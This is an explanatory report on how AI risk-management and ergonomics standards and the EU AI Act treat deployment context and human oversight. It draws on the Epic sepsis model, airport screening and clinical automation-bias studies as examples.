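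The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the score separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score's AUC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own studies at three sites had found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

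At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Applying the formula to the study's sensitivity of 33%, specificity of 83% and prevalence of about 7% gives the same 12%.

Low prevalence explains part of that 12%, but it cannot alone explain the fall in the AUC, which compares sick with well patients regardless of how many there are of each. Something else differed between Michigan and Epic's sites, such as the patients, the records or the definition of sepsis. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists the case definition as one of the strong influences on such figures, so some of the gap may come from how each team counted cases.

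Later studies confirmed that the site matters. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%. This means that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. Very large samples push this index up even when the differences are modest, but the differences here were large. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83 (good) for outside tests of version 1.

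The Michigan figures are out of date because Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the main change is that version 2 trains on each hospital's own data instead of using the same fixed weights everywhere. Version 2 performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

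The same study still found wide variation between institutions, a low PPV and a heavy burden of alerts. It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and plan how staff will handle false alarms, and it reports that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them locally. Even a better model therefore still needs to be checked in the setting where it is used. The four approaches below differ in whether they require anyone to make that check.

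### Establishing the context

The oldest approach comes from general risk management. ISO 31000, whose current edition dates from 2018, describes a cycle in which an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks. The organisation should first "establish the context" by describing its external circumstances, such as law, markets and public expectations, and its internal ones, such as its structure, resources and culture. It should also decide what level of risk it will accept. This order is sensible because a team that hasn't described a hospital ward can't tell which errors will matter there.

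However, ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. A hospital could count a lawsuit, a budget overrun and a patient's death as the same general kind of risk. The hospital has to establish its own context, which may or may not include how many patients each nurse looks after.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies this method to AI by keeping the structure of ISO 31000 and adding AI-specific guidance. Its annex on sources of risk includes the complexity of the environment, because a system in an open, changing place will encounter more situations that its developers didn't anticipate. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs the Act's risk management tasks with clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 to organise evidence while the European standards are unfinished. ISO/IEC 23894 is therefore useful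 as a checklist, but both it and ISO 31000 contain only recommendations, so they are advisory on the scale used here.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), of which Map concerns context. Its first item covers the system's intended purposes, the types of users, the relevant laws and norms, and the "prospective settings" in which the organisation will deploy it. Other items cover the system's knowledge limits, how people will use and oversee its output, and how proficient its operators are. NIST expects Map to inform an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all, which the European quality management draft does not include.

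An item under Measure comes closest to addressing the problem with the sepsis model. It calls for organisations to demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to those where it will be used. A hospital that followed it would have tested version 1 on its own records before relying on the alerts. But the framework is voluntary, so this item too is advisory.

The framework's text may also change for political reasons. In July 2025, the White House's *AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Most of Map would stay the same, but the revision might affect an item recommending that the people who establish the context reflect demographic diversity as well as broad expertise in the field and in user experience. That item has a practical purpose, because a team may overlook conditions that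 none of its members has lived or worked in.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

European product law starts from the product rather than the organisation. The draft prEN 18228, which JTC 21 wrote to support the AI Act's Article 9 on risk management, takes the same approach. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), its scope covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes "risk faced by organizations". It therefore covers the risk that the system overlooks a patient, but not the risk that the hospital is sued.

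The process starts with the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. From these, the provider identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they could cause harm. It then estimates the risks, compares them with its criteria, reduces them (the draft has a separate clause on the order of risk control) and evaluates the remaining risk. After release, it collects and reviews information from use.

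In this process, the draft addresses the setting mainly through definitions. It adopts the Act's definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", and the draft's notes add that it can be unintentional and involve any type of relevant user. Another note states that a provider evaluates performance in the context of use. "Real-world conditions testing" means temporary testing outside a laboratory, in the intended context or deployment environment, and can include a usability study.

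These definitions are good, but the obligations come from the numbered clauses that use them, such as 6.2.1 on intended purpose and 8.3 on real-world testing. The Act also pushes providers to consider a system's setting. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's duties into questions for developers of hiring tools. The risks to identify include those that arise from the interaction between the system and its environment. To answer the questions, a developer must list the foreseeable misuses and explain why its method of estimating risk suits the purpose.

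The draft's most important limit is in its scope clause, which requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The medical device standard ISO 14971, from which the draft takes its definition of a risk management file, does not specify them either, but in that industry sector standards and experienced assessors supply some of the missing levels. Providers of hiring or benefits software have much less to draw on.

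The law does not fill the gap either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's original impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines, and notes that the Act leaves part of the concrete assessment to the provider or deployer. A provider of a sepsis detector would therefore choose how to calculate the risk and how much is acceptable. Within what is foreseeable, it would also choose whether to calculate the risk for the unit with 20% prevalence or for the ward with 2%.

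On the scale, prEN 18228 is a required process. Its status is still that of a draft:

- The European enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, began on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which gave 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date.
- The enquiry ran until the end of July, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported.
- Germany then held a public enquiry on a German and English version from 11 September to 11 November, according to the catalogue entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), DIN being the German standards body.

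CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that succeeds at enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If JTC 21 used this measure, an objection about missing operating conditions would have to wait for the second edition. The measure isn't automatic, since EN 18286 did go to a formal vote after the committee had reviewed the comments.

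### Impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it and what to record. The record includes the system's purpose and unintended uses, its data and model, the interested parties, and the likely benefits and harms.

It also has a part on the deployment environment, which covers the geographical area, the languages spoken there, and the environment's complexity and constraints. These categories are more specific than ISO 31000's "external context". For example, an assessor using them would notice if a benefits chatbot trained in one official language was going to serve a district where many claimants speak another.

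ISO/IEC 42005 contains only recommendations, but the impact assessment clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to take into account the specific technical and societal context in which it deploys a system, and to document the result. The organisation must repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. These requirements apply to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it.

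This scope is valuable because a hospital certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has to assess its own deployment, whereas prEN 18228 is for the company that sold it the model. But the clause doesn't list the conditions to examine. A hospital could describe its wards in general terms, conclude that the benefits outweigh the harms and pass an audit without calculating how many alarms would be false.

### The sector approach

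Vehicle safety engineers have gone furthest in making a system's setting testable. Their basic tool is the operational design domain (ODD), a written statement of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated driving, sorts these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), the environment (weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A company might specify dry motorways in daylight at up to 110 km/h. Testers can then check performance at the limits of that domain, and engineers can design the vehicle to stop safely when it is about to leave the domain.

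ISO 21448, published in 2022, builds on functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, which deal with equipment that breaks down or contains faults. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera might mistake a floating plastic sheet for a wall because its design was inadequate for the conditions.

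The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known safe scenarios need little attention. Known hazardous ones need fixing. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult part, since nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. For the plastic sheet, the reasoning runs as follows:

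1. **Describe the function and its domain.** The system drives on motorways in daylight, and it brakes for obstacles.
2. **Identify what could go wrong and set a limit.** The car might brake hard for no reason and a following car might hit it. The manufacturer decides to accept no more than one such event in 100,000 hours of driving.
3. **Look for weaknesses and what exposes them.** The camera judges sheets and solid objects by similar features. Wind near building sites is a "triggering condition" that brings the weakness out.
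4. **Change the design or the domain.** Engineers can add a radar, limit how hard the car brakes on camera evidence alone, or exclude motorways with roadworks.
5. **Test the known hazards.** The team releases sheets in front of the car on a test track, at different speeds and in different light.
6. **Search for unknown hazards.** The team drives long distances on real roads and varies simulations at random, hoping to meet situations that it didn't plan.
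7. **Decide on release and keep watching.** If the evidence meets the limit, the manufacturer can release the system. It then monitors the cars in use, and each new problem it finds becomes a known hazard and goes back to step 3.

The limit in step 2 determines how much work step 6 takes. As with failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit takes about 300,000 hours without an event, or 24 million kilometres at an average of 80 km/h. A major software update may undermine the result. The rate at which testing finds new triggering conditions is also evidence. If the first 50,000 hours revealed 40 new conditions and the latest 50,000 revealed 2, fewer common ones probably remain undiscovered.

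Under ISO 21448, as under EN 18286, the manufacturer sets the limit, not the standard, so this is still a required process on the scale. However, the process is much more demanding than the one in EN 18286 because the manufacturer has to connect its limit to stated conditions, look for conditions it failed to state, and justify what is left.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends this reasoning to machine learning components. Safety requirements for the vehicle lead to requirements for the model and its training and test data. If the domain includes dusk, the data has to represent dusk adequately. This is also a required process. Without it, a company could list "dusk" in its written domain and have hardly any dusk images.

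UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard lists subjects the argument must address, including the domain, other road users, maintenance and what happens when the vehicle leaves its domain. It sets no pass mark for driving, but it requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the argument's claims still hold after release. For example, if the case includes the claim that a shuttle detects pedestrians at 40 metres at dusk, an indicator tracks this on the road, and a breach means that part of the argument has failed.

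That process is also required, and it deals with a changing environment better than anything else in these documents, because it treats the description of the setting as a claim that can turn out to be false.

| Approach | Document | Coverage of the setting | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the context | ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 | Advisory | Any organisation |
| Establishing the context | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advisory | Developers and users of AI |
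| Intended purpose and misuse | prEN 18228, May 2026 draft | Required process | Providers |
| Impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42005 | Advisory | Developers and users of AI |
| Impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 | Required process, with no list of conditions | Developers and users of AI |
| Sector approach | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Required process, with limits that the manufacturer sets | Vehicle makers and suppliers |
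| Sector approach | UL 4600 | Required process, with measurement after release | Makers of autonomous products |

None of them reaches the fourth level. The more detailed requirements apply to companies that sell systems, while most documents a hospital or employer could use are advisory. The exception, ISO/IEC 42001, is vague about what to examine.

### What stays thin

Several features of a workplace get little attention outside the vehicle standards, and some get little attention there too.

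**Workload** is the most obvious, because it follows from the prevalence calculation. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the unit with 20% prevalence spends about 14 minutes of nursing time for each infection it finds, and the ward with 2% spends about 64. A provider could publish this figure for a range of prevalences so that buyers could work out whether they have enough staff. None of the general documents requires this calculation, though a provider may include it under "conditions of use".

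**Staffing** is harder for a provider to control, because it can't hire nurses for its customers. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Ludovic Terren (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that the AI Act's duties for deployers focus on procedures such as record-keeping and do not cover whether an institution has the capacity, incentives or safeguards to use a system responsibly. He points out that a multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures falls into the same risk class as a small HR platform that uses an off-the-shelf tool. His article is an opinion piece with no data on outcomes, but the standards in the table support his argument on this point. The clause on personnel competence in the draft of prEN 18228 is among the requirements for the provider's own risk management system.

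The definition of misuse in prEN 18228 mentions **surrounding systems**, but most problems between systems involve no misuse. The second Epic model uses laboratory values, vital signs, medication records and nurses' assessments. If a hospital introduces new software that changes how often nurses record those assessments, the model's inputs change even though everyone is using the model correctly. The sepsis alert also competes for attention with every other alert on the ward, and testing one product in isolation does not measure that effect.

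**Local changes** are common. The studies in the Epic meta-analysis used three different alert thresholds, 5, 6 and 8, and each gives a different balance of missed cases and false alarms. Local training goes further and in effect gives each hospital its own model. This is a sensible response to differences between hospitals, but it makes results from other hospitals a weaker guide to local performance. The best of the four health systems reached an AUC of 0.92, but a fifth may get 0.82 or less. A general standard could require a test after each local training run. The EN 18286 draft requires review of changes to a system and continuing validation at a frequency the provider chooses, which may or may not mean a test at every site.

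**Drift away from the stated context** is perhaps the hardest to catch, because each step can be legitimate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that under the Act, deployers must use a high-risk system as the provider intended. The provider answers for reasonably foreseeable applications, but not for arbitrary uses far from the conditions it designed for. This division of responsibility works if the boundary is clear. When the hospital moved its detector from the unit to the wards, the share of correct alarms fell from 69% to 16%. If the stated purpose was "detecting infection in hospital inpatients", the move stayed within that purpose, so there was no misuse for the provider to foresee and no modification to report.

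A provider that monitored only sensitivity and specificity would also miss the problem. To detect it, the provider would need the hospital's data to monitor prevalence or the share of alarms that are false.

### Can a general standard name contexts?

Defenders of cross-sector standards usually argue that these standards can't list the conditions of every workplace and have to leave such details to sector-specific standards. The success of ISO 21448 supports this view, since it came from the automotive industry, which knows the road conditions its vehicles face.

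Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that assessing an AI system's general properties without a defined operating envelope is intractable, because there are too many possible uses. She compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every domain.

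But she draws a different conclusion from it and proposes an ODD for AI systems of all kinds. It has five categories to fill in: the application, the users and other people involved, the points at which the system interacts with the world, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through every category, even where they see no risk at first, and look for hazards that arise when the categories combine. A bank and a hospital would use the same template with different entries.

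A general standard can name the variables that describe a setting and leave their values to the provider or the sector. Providers test every classifier at some prevalence, and people who respond to alarms can handle only so many an hour, whether the alarms concern fraud, infections or track defects. A committee that knows nothing about nursing can still require a provider to state the range of prevalence for which its claims hold.

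A list can easily miss such things. Khlaaf's own template distinguishes nine roles for a human in the loop, including a "warm body", but has no field for prevalence, workload or staffing. It also doesn't say how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which she describes as an open problem. Filling in the template would prompt the right people to talk to each other, but the resulting document could be long and still omit the one number that mattered in the sepsis case.

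A better objection is that an ODD works for cars partly because speed, rain and road type are measurable, and a car can often detect that it has left its domain. A hiring tool can't detect that a manager has started to treat its ranking as final, or that a department has lost half its reviewers. Some of the conditions that make a workplace safe or unsafe may be impossible to record on a form, and a standard that required providers to list every social condition would mostly produce paperwork. That is a reason to start with countable conditions, such as prevalence, cases per person and time per case, rather than leave those out too.

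Leaving operating conditions to sector standards also assumes that each sector has such standards. Road vehicles have ISO 21448, and medical devices have a long tradition of risk management. Recruitment, exam scoring and benefits administration have no standards of comparable depth, although the AI Act classes many AI systems used in these areas as high-risk. For those uses, the conditions that the general standard omits will usually go unstated unless a provider or buyer writes them down.

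## Do standards cover how people work with the system?

A provider can state how many cases a reviewer should handle in an hour, but it needs human factors research to know how many wrong outputs the reviewer will catch at that pace. Much of this field began with wartime work on pilots and radar operators. The research matters for AI standards because many of them rely, as the AI Act does, on a person to notice the system's mistakes.

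### What can go wrong between a person and a machine

An airport security officer might look at X-ray images of bags while an AI system marks the suspicious ones. The officer has to stay attentive, but people are poor at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A better AI system leaves fewer errors for the officer to find, so the officer may get worse at finding them.

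Workload can be too high or too low. An officer who has four seconds for each bag skips checks, and one who has waited forty minutes for an alert stops concentrating.

The officer also needs situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Officers who see only the marked bags may lose track of what ordinary luggage looks like that day, for example when half the passengers are going skiing. They would then have nothing to compare a strange shape with.

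Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which the machine gives no warning and the person does nothing, from errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. A trial that plants only false alarms would not measure errors of omission, such as officers letting through a knife that the machine failed to mark.

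People need time to take back control from a machine that has been acting on its own. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people in a driving simulator take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been busy with another task took a median of about 6 seconds, so a designer who allows only that long will leave half of them too little time. The slowest took 21 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 185 metres in 6 seconds and 640 metres in 21.

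People also lose skills they don't use. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator with the difficult part and less practice for it.

### Why a reviewer is not an independent safeguard

Providers often present human review as a second layer of protection, and a simple calculation makes it look very strong. If the AI misses 5% of the bags that contain a knife and an officer working alone misses 10%, multiplying the two gives 0.5%, or 5 missed knives in every 1,000. But this calculation assumes independence, meaning that the officer is as good at finding the knives the AI misses as at finding any others. The general formula does not need that assumption:

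P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI misses)

If the officer misses 60% of the knives that the AI misses, both miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of knives, or 30 in every 1,000, which is six times the first figure. The officer is still useful, but catches 40% of the AI's misses instead of 90%.

The officer's miss rate on these bags can be high for two reasons, which need different remedies. Some knives are hard for anyone to see, such as a blade lying edge-on behind a laptop. Of the 50 knives the AI misses, the officer might miss 20 for that reason even with the AI switched off. The officer might miss another 10 because the AI hadn't marked the bag, which made it look safer. If the checkpoint showed the AI's result only after the officer had decided, the officer could find those 10 but would still miss the 20. To separate the two effects, a provider can give the same difficult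 cases to two similar groups of people and show the AI's output to only one group.

The formula also counts a knife as found if either the officer or the AI finds it, but the officer can dismiss a correct alert and let the bag through. If officers dismiss 4% of the 950 correct alerts, another 38 knives get past, which brings the total missed to 68, compared with 50 for the AI alone. Officers have a good reason to dismiss alerts, since most are false and nobody wants to search every traveller. A provider could still truthfully state that a person reviews every alert, even though the combined system misses more knives than the AI does alone.

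### What the studies have found

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this dependence in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to grade 40 mammograms by level of suspicion. The radiologists also saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these grades wrong. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

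A marketed product would probably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. It isn't clear whether radiologists would do better or worse in practice than in the study. Frequent errors might have put them on their guard, so they might handle rare ones worse, but they might also take more care with real patients.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases and scored 73% on average, against 85% for the other group. The trial was small. It also had no group working without the model, so the difference combines the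 harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

The broadest evidence comes from older experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI at the task and hurt where the AI was better. The systems tested were far weaker than those of 2026, so AI probably now outperforms people at many more tasks.

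Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows that a good division of work between AI and radiologists can still succeed. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening processes. In the usual process, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, AI first sorted the images by risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the AI-supported process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual process, and reduced the reading work by 44%.

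Jessie Gommers and colleagues then reported the trial's interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial needed only to show that the AI-supported process was not clearly worse. Interval cancers give a rough count of the cancers that screening missed, though some develop only afterwards. MASAI measured how the radiologists and the software performed together, which almost no standard requires. A small company selling a hiring tool could not run a trial of that size, but it could run a much smaller one that measures how people perform with the tool.

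None of these trials lasted long enough to examine skill loss. The best-known evidence on that is Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

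Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. When they used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, so the patients or the workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but weak evidence of how quickly that performance declines.

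In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies from other industries where failures can kill people or do serious damage. They found seven groups of factors that influence the interaction, including users' expectations, the interface, the accuracy users perceive and the variety of places of use. But researchers most often measured the interaction through subjective reports, such as trust and attitudes. These reports can make a poor interaction look good, since an officer who accepts everything the AI recommends would probably report high trust in it. Bach and colleagues also found that researchers had no agreed term for human-AI interaction. A standards committee that may write only verifiable requirements would have had little research to draw on.

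### What the ergonomics standards require

ISO has a separate committee for ergonomics, which wrote the ISO 9241 series on how people interact with systems. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, note that its general principles do not depend on a particular technology and apply to interactive systems of every type. The main process standard, ISO 9241-210, dates from 2019 and contains both requirements and recommendations. It has four activities, which the design team repeats as often as necessary:

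1. Describe the users, their tasks and the environment they work in.
2. Specify what the users require.
3. Produce designs that meet those requirements.
4. Evaluate the designs from the users' point of view.

For the checkpoint, a provider would visit airports, learn how long officers spend on each bag and try out prototypes with them. This would probably uncover many faults in the interface. The standard doesn't specify what share of knives officers must find, so it counts as a required process on the scale used here.

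ISO/TR 9241-810, from 2020, is the part of the series closest to AI. According to Zhao and Xu, it covers robots and software agents, systems that people don't notice they are interacting with, and conflicts between several automated systems in the same place. Few AI standards mention such conflicts, though they would be familiar to an officer with three alarm systems. ISO/TR 9241-810 is a Technical Report, so it gives information rather than requirements.

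IEC 62366-1, the usability engineering standard for medical devices, has the most extensive requirements. The manufacturer must describe the users and the conditions of use, identify user mistakes that could cause harm, and write scenarios in which they could happen. It then tests early designs with users, improves them, and carries out a final (summative) evaluation to show that people can use the finished interface safely. The manufacturer must define its own criteria for success, so this standard too requires a process, although a demanding one, rather than a specific result.

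Under the definitions in IEC 62366-1, a manufacturer could overlook how users respond to an AI system's mistakes. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A device malfunction does not count. If a sepsis model gives a sick patient a low score and the doctor reads it correctly and acts on it, the manufacturer could treat the score as a software problem and the doctor's action as normal use. It could then finish both analyses without learning how often doctors notice a wrong score. IEC 62366-1 allows a manufacturer to include wrong scores in its final evaluation, and a careful one would, but the standard does not specifically require it.

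ANSI/HFES 400, a US standard from 2021, rates how ready a system is for the people who will use it. Its nine "human readiness levels" are modelled on the technology readiness levels that NASA made popular. The human levels start with basic research on human performance. At level 7, representative users have tested the design in its operational environment, and at level 9, people are using the system successfully while the organisation monitors how they perform. A project manager can thus see when the software is almost finished but the work on how people will use it is still at early simulations. The scale has no minimum level for release, but a buyer can write one into a contract.

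### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a Technical Specification from 2024, covers how to keep automated AI systems under control. It addresses whether an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, and what resources the transfer takes. It also addresses how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, such as when a driver does not respond. The framework is useful for handovers, but it mainly covers people as controllers. Some people who work with AI systems never take control from them, such as a reviewer who approves 300 benefit refusals a day.

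The AI committee SC 42 is extending this work in ISO/IEC 42105. According to the record of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it covers human control and monitoring of AI systems and is for all types of organisation, which would include deployers as well as providers. It reached the draft stage in November 2025, and Germany collected comments on the ISO/IEC text until 16 February 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development in July. It will probably be advisory, since it is titled as guidance.

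A newer proposal, ISO/IEC 25880 on "human-machine teaming", could be firmer because it would contain requirements as well as guidance on how organisations put such teams into practice. It is one of the few proposals aimed at the organisation that decides how many people review the system's output and how long they have. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, described the proposal in February 2026. The ballot on whether to start the project ran until 20 April.

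### Article 14 of the AI Act

In the EU, the law has moved ahead of the standards. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervision agency, reproduces Article 14 in a non-binding guide for companies. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

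- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Naming automation bias in a law was a step forward, but the duty attached to it is mild. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from a German association for electrical engineering, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, but the Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. At the checkpoint, a provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and the officers could still miss 60% of the knives that the AI misses.

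In a related criticism, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the awareness duty mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also doubt that authorities can easily enforce this duty, and propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction. The standards could then change with the evidence, though compliance would be hard to audit when studies disagree.

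Article 14 can also be read more strictly. Its first paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if it misses most of the errors. The provider would then need evidence that the people overseeing the system catch errors in practice. Until a court or a harmonised standard settles what "effectively" means, most companies will probably document only the five abilities.

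The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. Separate checks matter for the joint-miss calculation because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer adds much less protection. Even reviewers who work separately may both defer to the match the system shows them.

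Deployers have duties too. As VDE explains, they must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and suspend its use if risks or malfunctions arise. The law sets no minimum time per case. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, also weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy, but only to take measures to support its development. If Qazi and colleagues are right about trained doctors, general training would not have been enough anyway, so this change matters less than it seems.

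Another change in the same law may matter more to factory workers. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the legislators removed the Machinery Regulation from Annex I, Section A of the Act. That section lists the product laws under which the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, apply directly. The article argues that AI in machines now performs safety functions that guards or human judgement used to perform.

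AESIA goes beyond awareness by recommending a "forced error mode", in which the system makes mistakes on purpose to test its users' judgement, and training that ends in an assessment. Many airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a fictitious weapon into the image of a real bag and records whether the security officer reports it.

This would be harder in a benefits office, which would have to catch every planted refusal before it reached a claimant. Planted errors also mean that reviewers see more errors, which should keep them more alert, going by Wolfe and colleagues' results. But if the office stopped planting errors, it could no longer rely on the score.

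### Where the European oversight requirements went

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 left the details of oversight to another European draft, prEN 18229-1, but prEN 18229-1 is now about logging.

Its scope used to be wider. A record from the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025), describes Part 1 of the framework as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. In February 2026, ETUC still gave it that title and reported that the working group had sent its version to the European Commission before the public enquiry. The split then happened within a few months:

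- On 11 March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) registered a new Part 3, "Transparency and human oversight".
- On 28 May, Part 1 went to enquiry. Its scope in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is logging alone.
- On 29 May, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Germany opened its project on Part 3, now only about human oversight.
- By July, Portail Qualité listed three parts: logging, transparency and human oversight.

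Transparency therefore has its own document, prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope in almost the same words as the other two. The number 18229-2 previously belonged to a draft on accuracy and robustness, so older guides that refer to Part 2 can also be misleading.

The split probably has two causes. The European Commission had requested standards for logging, transparency and human oversight as separate areas. Logging was also further along, because the technical work had been done internationally. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how prEN 18229-1 builds on ISO/IEC 24970, which had just reached its final draft, and connects it to the Act's Article 12 on record-keeping. The split let the committee send out the logging text without waiting for agreement on oversight. The catalogue entry for Part 1 gives an expected publication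 date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

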